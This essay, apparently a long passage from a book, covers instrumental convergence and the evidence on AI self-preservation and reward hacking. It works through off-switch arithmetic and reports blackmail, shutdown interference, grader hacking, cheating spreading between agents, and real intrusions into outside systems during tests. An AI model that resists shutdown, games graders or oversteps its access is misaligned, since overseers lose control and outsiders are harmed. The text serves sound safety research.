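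He allowed for exceptions. A machine that has achieved a goal nothing can undo has no further reason to preserve itself. A machine whose supergoal is to end its own existence will not develop a subgoal of surviving.

Yudkowsky concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI". A subgoal has only the value that its supergoal gives it, so a machine that gathers computers to help people has no reason to take them from a hospital. But this applies only to a machine that is already friendly. Yudkowsky also listed turning human bodies into computers as a convergent subgoal, as in the Riemann story. A machine would have reason to do this even if the extra computing power helped only slightly, unless something in its goal counted against it. He called this the main reason for making sure the first superintelligence was friendly.

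### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the idea much more prominent at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. An earlier speaker had discussed military robots and suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro answered that even a chess robot could be dangerous, according to the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He meant this to apply to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however it was built. His paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), says that such systems will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

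Self-improvement is one of these drives. Suppose the robot could raise its win rate from 50% to 51% by rewriting its program, but the rewrite would take time in which it could have won five games. It would make up those wins after 500 games and keep benefiting for as long as it played. A careless rewrite could also change its goals, so it would study itself closely first. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a capable machine would look for a way around the ban, for instance by building a second machine to do the forbidden computing. But Bales and colleagues report an argument by Peter Salib that an AI, like its human designers, may be unable to control the goals of an improved successor, and may therefore avoid improving itself.

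Omohundro also expected machines to become more rational. In his example, a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays £10 for each move to a city it likes better, after three moves it is back where it started and £30 poorer. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid all such traps only by acting as if it maximised expected utility, which is its average score across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A machine that could rewrite itself might remove faults like this before any competitor found and exploited them.

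The drive to become more rational is probably weaker than Omohundro suggested. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that an agent loses little by being slightly inconsistent, and saves some effort, if it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker who would exploit the inconsistency. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's claim, tests it against humans, who are intelligent but seldom try to become more rational. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the drive.

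A machine would usually protect its utility function as well. If someone tried to make the chess robot play checkers too, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro granted three exceptions:

- A machine's goal may refer to its own utility function. For example, it may want the function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible.
- The function may take up so much storage that the machine does better to delete parts it never expects to use.
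- A machine in a conflict may add a desire for revenge and show it to its opponent, because a credible threat can prevent an attack. Omohundro credited this case to the researcher Carl Shulman.

He considered the first two unlikely in practice. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later added that a machine might accept changes to its goals to avoid something worse. For instance, a defeated military system might agree to keep only some of its goals rather than be destroyed. Bostrom noted that people change their goals willingly. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake.

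Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object to the whole idea in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it does not break this requirement. One reader replied that people will probably build AIs that judge the whole future by their present values, roughly as humans do. A robot that compares futures by how much chess they contain will count the loss of its goal, in advance, as a loss of chess. If the reply is right, whether a machine tries to preserve its goal depends on how developers build it, not on rationality alone.

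The chess robot would also want more resources, such as computing power, money, chess books and tutors. Omohundro thought it might break into computers and rob banks to get them, since nothing in its utility function counts against theft. It would rather have resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them. It would also try to use them efficiently. If another hour of computing would win two more games when spent on openings and five when spent on endgames, the robot would shift time to endgames until an extra hour won as many games in either. The drive for efficiency is mostly welcome, and Omohundro noted that it could lead to better ways of using solar energy.

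Finally, the robot would protect itself, because it could play no more chess if someone unplugged it. It might keep copies of its data in several places and guard against intruders. If it expected a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it might try to stop that person permanently.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves and positions its designers told it to search, so it cannot discover a plan that involves the plug, however much computing power it has. This is right about Deep Blue, but it is much less reassuring about an agent whose designers have already given it email, money and a model of the people around it. The warehouse agent can consider persuading its manager not to replace it, because writing to the manager is part of its job.

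### What an off switch is worth

A numerical example shows why a robot could have a reason to protect itself. Suppose it values each of its next 100 games at 1, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before the first game. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it gives up two games to disable the switch, it is certain to play the other 98. Disabling the switch is better by 8, and would still be better if it meant giving up any number of games below ten.

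The robot can reach this answer without any fear of death, and the same calculation applies if its goal is to make paperclips or keep costs low. But the calculation assumes that people press the switch at random. Suppose instead that they press it only when letting the robot play would do serious harm, and that the robot's utility function counts this harm, so that playing in those cases is worth −2,000 overall. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 90, because the robot scores 0 when people stop it. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × (−2,000), or about −112.

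Counting the harm changes the decision. Even if a robot that counted only games understood why people wanted to stop it, it would still compare 98 with 90.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a general version of this situation. A robot is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value to a human, U. Its goal is to do what is best for her. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U over everything it thinks possible; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

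If the human is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The value of waiting is the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. In the example, if there were no penalty for disabling the switch, acting at once would be worth −110, switching off 0, and waiting 90. Waiting is strictly best whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even if it is almost sure that its plan is good, because it can use the information in her decision without giving anything up.

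This result depends on the human judging well. Suppose a harmful session is worth only −20, and people mistakenly stop 5% of the harmless sessions. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 = 85.5, while disabling it is worth 0.9 × 98 − 0.1 × 20 = 86.2. The robot does slightly better by disabling the switch, and it may even be right to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

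They also proved that a robot certain of what the human wants should defer to her only if she never makes a mistake. Uncertainty about her wishes therefore gives the robot a reason to let her switch it off, and that reason weakens as it learns more about what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance that designers would need. A robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to people it considers irrational, while one that is too uncertain asks permission so often that it is not much use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot signals about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

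The weak point of the game is the assumption that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. Training can fail to produce that goal, as the coin game showed, and uncertainty about something else is no substitute for it. If a paperclip-making machine is unsure how many paperclips its plan will produce, a person's objection matters to it only if she knows more than it does about making paperclips.

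### Bostrom's more careful claim

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. He listed five things that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably try to do: survive, keep their final goals unchanged, think better, improve their technology and gain resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue something that helps with most of their goals, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

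He also qualified these claims. A software agent that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy, so keeping its goals may matter more to it than surviving. More intelligence is not always worth the resources it requires. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may also decide that gathering more resources is not worth the effort if it has no easy way to obtain and use them, or if it has strong rivals.

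Bostrom's most alarming prediction was that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to expand without limit if it could build space probes that copied themselves. A single successful launch could bring it the resources of many star systems, so even small benefits would justify the expansion. This assumes much more than the switch-off example, which only requires a robot that can see and reach the plug.

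He also warned against trusting a machine because it currently benefits from behaving well. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for years because they supply its electricity. If it later predicts that it can calculate more digits without people, it may stop cooperating at once.

### Cooperation or conflict

A machine that seeks resources may still do best by trading for them. Carl Shulman pointed out in 2010 that a machine with Omohundro's drives has to weigh cooperation against conflict, and that its choice depends on the outcome it expects from each.

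Suppose that the chess robot can play 60 games a year on computers it rents honestly, or 100 if it seizes the computers. If it tries to seize them and fails, people switch it off and it plays none. Trying therefore yields an average of 100 games multiplied by the chance of success, which beats renting only if that chance is above 60%. A weak robot would do better to rent, but one with a 90% chance would average 90 games by trying to seize the computers. If success would bring a million games, even a robot with a one in 10,000 chance would average 100 games, which is still more than it gets from renting. But a robot that values only the first 60 games has no reason to take the risk, because renting already provides them.

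People can influence each of these numbers by making cooperation more rewarding, making theft less likely to succeed, and giving the robot limited goals. These measures work even if nobody corrects the robot's values, but they may stop working as it becomes more powerful.

### What the theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments in words, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put part of the argument into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide an imaginary universe into regions and give an agent a utility function that adds up the scores of all the regions. The agent always finds the best possible plan, and it is indifferent to what happens in one region, which might be where people live.

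Suppose the agent can take more resources out of this region than it uses there, and that these resources would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. The theorem shows that every best plan then takes resources from the region. A plan that takes none can do no better elsewhere than the agent's best result without those resources, and by assumption the agent can do better with them.

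An agent that cares a little about the region may still take its resources. For example, if the region's condition can change the agent's total score by at most 5, and using the region's resources elsewhere would add 8, the agent takes them. An agent that cares a lot about the region may also be a problem for people who live there and want something different. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that, in a toy universe made of bits, such an agent rearranges the region to suit its own values and uses up what is left over.

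The mathematics is simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, but it helps in assessing a common reply, made by the physicist Frank Tipler, that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. The agent can take those abundant resources and ours as well. It will leave Earth alone only if taking Earth's resources would use up more than it gains, or if it cares enough about what is there. The theorem also confirms Shulman's point, since the agent trades with people only while it gains more from trade than from force.

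But the agent in the model knows everything relevant and never misses a good plan, so the model shows what would benefit a perfect planner. A real machine might never think of the plan. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only awkwardly.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a different set of results, about which choices are best under most of the goals an agent might have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and then criticises these results. For example, a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three places where it could stay. Its goal depends only on where it ends up and gives the four possibilities different scores. If we shuffle those scores in every possible way, being off is best in a quarter of cases and staying on is best in the rest. With 99 places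 in the room, staying on is best in 99% of cases.

The theorems extend this reasoning to agents that keep moving and value the near future more than the distant one. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve valuable outcomes, averaged over the goals an agent might have. They prove that, in certain symmetrical environments, having more options brings at least as much power as having fewer, under most ways of shuffling the scores. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others.

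### The philosophers' objections

A thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would probably pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power is useful. Thorstad argues that neither Turner's theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish this.

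In one of his objections, he replaces the robot's single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep forever and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem favours going there, so people could make a robot safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible robot would see that Dreamland is much like being off, then counting states is not a good guide to what a robot would do.

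He makes a similar objection to shuffling the scores. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if we swapped the scores, but that does not mean he helps her only by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would mean that most ways of shuffling the scores favour a crime, but it would not make him more dangerous. A machine's behaviour depends on the goals its training gives it, and the theorems do not model training.

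Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is persuasive, but it doesn't undermine the switch-off calculation, because the robot that compared 98 with 90 used only its own goal and didn't count states or shuffle scores. The robot's goal does have to cover games and leave out harm, and Thorstad doubts that capable machines would have such a crude goal. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understood why this would be wrong, but Hacker-Opus also appeared well behaved when there was no sign of a grader.

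In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the idea by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. She may care about her own actions as well as their results. He proves that, for any two actions, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. If there are three actions, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each. So rationality alone doesn't make her prefer seizing a power station to dancing.

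Gallow does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep her present desires in many situations, and to choose actions that lead to further choices. To illustrate the last tendency, suppose she can take only one of ten prizes, offered one per day. The first prize has an even chance of beating any particular later prize, but only a one-in-ten chance of beating all nine, so she will probably wait.

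A preference for further choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, her preference for more choices favours Russian roulette. Gallow also points out that a world without people might offer her fewer choices, because other agents create decisions for her to make. He concludes that the tendencies give weak support at best to the claim that catastrophe is the likely result.

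The usual reply is that nobody will build Sia, a machine with random desires, just as nobody picks designs at random from Yudkowsky's map of possible minds. Bales and colleagues raise this point against both sides, since the goals that are useful to study in general may differ from those that future systems actually have. Many random desires would also leave a machine indifferent or hostile to its own work. People pay for machines that finish long tasks, and an early shutdown would interfere most with the goals of those machines.

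*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives another answer to Gallow. It treats people's ability to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine, and works out the direction of the resulting incentive from assumptions about persistence, without assigning probabilities to different goals. But it concedes that knowing the direction and not the size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, disabling the switch saves the chess robot an expected ten games, but if doing so would lose it eleven, it leaves the switch alone.

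Another difficulty is that what counts as power may depend on the goal. A large army helps with conquest but not with proving theorems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that controls almost everything can pursue almost any goal. The argument is therefore weakest for the modest systems that people can study now.

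### What researchers saw in 2025

By 2025, language models were capable enough for researchers to test the idea directly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In the best-known test, the model's goal conflicted with the company's new plans. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

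These rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately closed off most harmless ways for the model to protect its goal and placed the compromising information where it could hardly miss it. At the time, they knew of no such case in real use. The model may also have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. However, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. If it had only been playing a part, one might expect it to commit blackmail at least as often when it recognised the fiction. But a model that suspects a test may also behave well because it thinks it is being watched, in which case such tests would make it look safer than it is.

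Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly. It gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow it, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation than self-preservation. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade then ran a much larger set of tests and found that some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still sometimes interfered despite clear instructions. In one condition the rate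 reached 97%. The results varied widely with the wording and placement of the instructions, and with how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

The two explanations are more similar than they appear. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its problems is doing what Omohundro predicted of the chess robot, which also has no wish to live. But his robot would not stop resisting if the instruction were clearer, because a clearer instruction would not change how many games it could play. A model that stops resisting when the instruction is clearer was probably trying to follow its instructions and had misjudged which one mattered more.

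We might tell these cases apart by changing how much work a model loses by disabling its off switch. If it resists to get more work done, it should stop once disabling the switch loses more work than it saves. If it is acting out a familiar story about rebellious machines, that loss should matter much less than how closely its situation resembles the story.

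## What unintended behaviour have real systems shown?

The shutdown tests on o3 are among many cases in which a machine did something its operators did not want. The earliest, from the 1990s, involved programs too simple to represent what anybody wanted. By 2026, the cases included break-ins at real companies.

The cases differ in kind as well as in seriousness. In some, a blind search finds a loophole in how its results are scored. In others, an agent works around a restriction it was told about, or the machine or its operators make a mistake. Loopholes call for better scoring, and mistakes call for more skill or care. It is less clear what to do about an agent that works around a rule already in its instructions.

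### Loopholes found by blind search

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims bred simulated animals made of jointed blocks. His program built a population of random bodies, each with a small control network, scored them on a task such as moving quickly over land, and made the next generation from altered copies of the best. Sims hoped for creatures that walked, but a tall, rigid body could also move quickly for a moment by toppling over. He therefore let each body collapse and come to rest before measuring its speed. He also warned that evolving creatures would exploit any bug in the simulated physics, down to rounding errors.

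In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm describe training a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but at first did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the starting point.

The rider can earn more points by circling than by reaching the goal. Suppose it earns a point for every metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points in total. A circle 60 metres across earns about 60 points a lap, so 17 laps earn more than reaching the goal, and the rider can keep circling. If it also loses a point for every metre it moves away from the goal, each full lap earns nothing overall.

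A system can do exactly what it was asked to do, but in a way its designer did not expect. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. He gave it no clock, which an engineer would normally want for this job, but after a few thousand generations it worked. Thompson then held parts of the circuit at a constant value, one at a time, to see which ones it needed. It needed some parts that had no connection leading to the output. The circuit apparently depended on physical quirks of that piece of silicon, and it worked less well when he moved it to another area of the same chip.

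Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. In *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), they report that one result was a radio. It used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers, so it would have been useless in a room without them. The score measured only the output, so a circuit could score well by amplifying an outside signal instead of generating its own.

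Joel Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. After he randomised the inputs, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time. A program that used it half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

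The programs in Ofria's experiment were not aware of being tested. Ofria deleted those that looked fast in the test, so only those that looked slow remained. A machine can therefore come to behave differently under test without any plan to deceive, which matters when people interpret the behaviour of more capable systems.

These early cases are good evidence that experts often fail to foresee what will score well, even in simulations they wrote themselves. They aren't evidence that machines resist correction, since the towers did nothing to stop Sims from changing the rule, and they wasted little more than computer time. We also can't estimate from them how often searches go wrong. Lehman and colleagues collected the stories from other researchers because people in the field usually treat such results as bugs, fix them and publish something else.

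Training a language model is also a search, and it can find equally silly loopholes. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, Rogero (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins unusually often. OpenAI had built a scoring model to encourage a nerdy personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Training made such answers more common, and OpenAI then used some of them to train newer models.

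### Cheating on tests

The bicycle learner had no concept of a destination, so it could not have known it was failing to reach one. Language models can usually describe what their users want, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that they sometimes do something else anyway.

METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. The test compared the program's answer with a correct one and timed the program. o3 wrote a program that searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the part of the system that made the timing accurate. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

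METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on a large set of software tasks. On a second set, made up of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and METR found it in every run of one task. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in the second set, which made the program easier to get around and may also have suggested the idea of cheating. The research tasks were also harder.

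These figures may be too low. METR's staff looked for impossibly high scores, had another model read the transcripts, and then checked the suspicious runs by hand. When they compared the two methods on an older model, both found the same two cases, but the transcript reader alone found two more and the score search alone found one more. Some cases were hard to classify. In one coding task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR counted this as cheating.

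Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference, and none of the wordings METR tried came close to stopping it. METR ran one task 20 times with each wording, and Rogero reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original prompt and in 16 when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." When METR told it to use only methods the designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19. It cheated in 14 runs when the prompt explained that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 runs for each wording, a difference of two or three runs means little, so the request to use intended methods probably did not increase cheating.

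People who attempted METR's tasks had a cash incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in the same way. The comparison slightly understates how much people cheated, because they had easier ways to do it, such as starting the clock late, and a few did. A model may also treat a test as a puzzle in which an unusual solution is welcome. On some tasks, o3 reliably judged that its trick was what the user wanted. That explanation doesn't fit the graphics task, where o3 judged that the user didn't want the trick.

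A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later face. Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

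OpenAI had seen related behaviour itself. According to *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety documentation, Sol fabricated research results and copied files containing login credentials without permission. METR says the incidents OpenAI shared with it included some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

Other evaluators also report high rates, though some may be measuring less serious behaviour. Rogero cites a study by the coding company Cursor, which had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming test. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This ruins the test, but looking up an existing fix is sensible in ordinary programming work. Rogero's example from Alibaba's Qwen team is harder to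 excuse. After the team blocked the commands its agents were using to fetch answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands.

Studies also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Two of the studies that Rogero reviews found that they generally do, but one found an exception in OpenAI's models and the other in Anthropic's. A third study found that more capable models cheated less. This disagreement makes it risky to extrapolate from any one test.

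The results support the earlier reply to Hibbard and Loosemore more than they support fears about long-term goals. A model that steals an answer key is trying to pass the current test, much as Hacker-Opus was, and none of METR's examples required a goal that lasted beyond the task.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read each other's work, so agents can copy each other's tricks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

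Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous code as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

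Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations. The word "accepted" may work as permission, or the file may simply show agents how to do something they could not otherwise do. To tell these apart, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But 68% is still high, and most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected, so seeing the method must matter too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway.

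In these experiments, the rejected work stayed in the file as a worked example, though a manager would probably expect rejecting it to be enough. Deleting it might help more than labelling it, but Vaid did not test that.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But when the file had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

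Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How much cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on details of the task that nobody yet understands.

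Models also responded differently to seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, while every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat. But in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the result does not establish that Anthropic's models are more honest in general.

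The 94% figure applies to one kind of situation, where honest work always fails and the system has visibly approved a dishonest alternative. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents have also cheated without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical statements in the proof-checking language Lean. One agent ran into a real bug, where the grader cut off expressions with nested brackets, and found a harmless way around it. It then noticed a larger gap in the grader, which blocked only four commands and did not stop an agent from redefining the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true.

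The agent saved this discovery in its notes as a breakthrough. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Lean's logic was sound here, because the altered statements were true. The first agent went from an honest repair to a fraud, and in both steps it got past a grader that was blocking it.

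### Tests that reached the real internet

Until 2026, most known cheating harmed only the people running the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, apparently to get answers to the tests they were taking.

According to Rogero, the models had spent more than two months before the break-in exploiting a system that OpenAI used internally to manage software. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI did not know about this until the system crashed in early July. The company then removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they reached the internet. Digital Trends reports that they hacked four other organisations as well as Hugging Face.

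The incident partly resembles Vaid's experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds that bad behaviour seems to have spread among the agents through an improvised message board, though how strong the effect was is unclear. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. In Vaid's networks, the warnings that slowed the spread came from honest agents that Vaid had planted.

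In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). It discovered a fourth in August, from a test the previous January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during a security exercise. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

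People bear much of the fault here. Claude's instructions in the exercise were to attack a fictional target, but someone had left a real one within reach. A more careful agent would still have stopped when the evidence began to suggest that the target was real. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 instead reasoned that it was fictional, which counts against the model, though as something closer to negligence than to defiance.

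Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model, Mythos 5, and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Digital Trends describes the most serious case, in which an agent invented fake online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. Like OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident, Mythos 5 ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the 9-in-43 rate does not apply to the public version.

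These incidents show that an agent pursuing an ordinary test score may harm outsiders, even without hostility or grand ambition. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, but did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals. The published facts about the 2026 incidents are consistent with that description. They are also consistent with the worse possibility that an agent had longer-term aims, since such an agent might break into the same systems.

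### The softbot and the deleted files

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a software agent could obey its user without harming them, long before anyone could build such agents. They imagined a "softbot", or software robot, whose user tells it to reduce disk usage to below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule. An agent must never break a "dont-disturb" rule, even if its user orders it to. A "restore" rule, such as one to compress files again after opening them, ranks below the user's commands. The agent may break it temporarily, and should clean up afterwards if it can do so without failing at its task.

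For example, a dont-disturb rule might require that every file either exists on the disk or has a copy on tape. The agent's planner checks each action against this rule before adding it to the plan. Deleting a document with no copy would break the rule, so the planner can either copy the document to tape first or look for another way to free space. If neither is possible, it refuses the request. The rule covers only damage the agent itself would cause, so the agent doesn't have to restore a document that someone else already deleted.

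The check is quick because the agent doesn't need to compare every possible plan to find the best one. But it relies on three demanding assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about its starting point, nothing else changes the world while it acts, and each action has exactly the effects the agent expects. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that relaxing these assumptions was among the most important open problems.

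In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it repeatedly not to change anything without permission. When he questioned the agent, it confirmed this but wrongly said that he could not recover the data. Replit apologised and began separating live databases from the ones its agent works on.

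In the same month, a user of Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On the user's system, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file to the name given for the folder. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, and the user lost nearly all of them.

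The two losses had different causes. Replit's agent clearly broke a rule in its instructions. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner would have rejected the action, but a language model has no such planner, and an instruction in its prompt only makes an action less likely. Gemini's error was to proceed as if the command to create the folder had worked. The 1994 planner might have made the same error, because it too would have assumed that the command had worked. A rule about harm protects the files only if the agent correctly predicts what its actions will do.

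Developers can still put the check outside the model, in ordinary software that blocks any deletion without a backup. Replit did roughly this by keeping the agent away from live data. Such checks work best for harms that someone has thought to list, and Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have listed them all.

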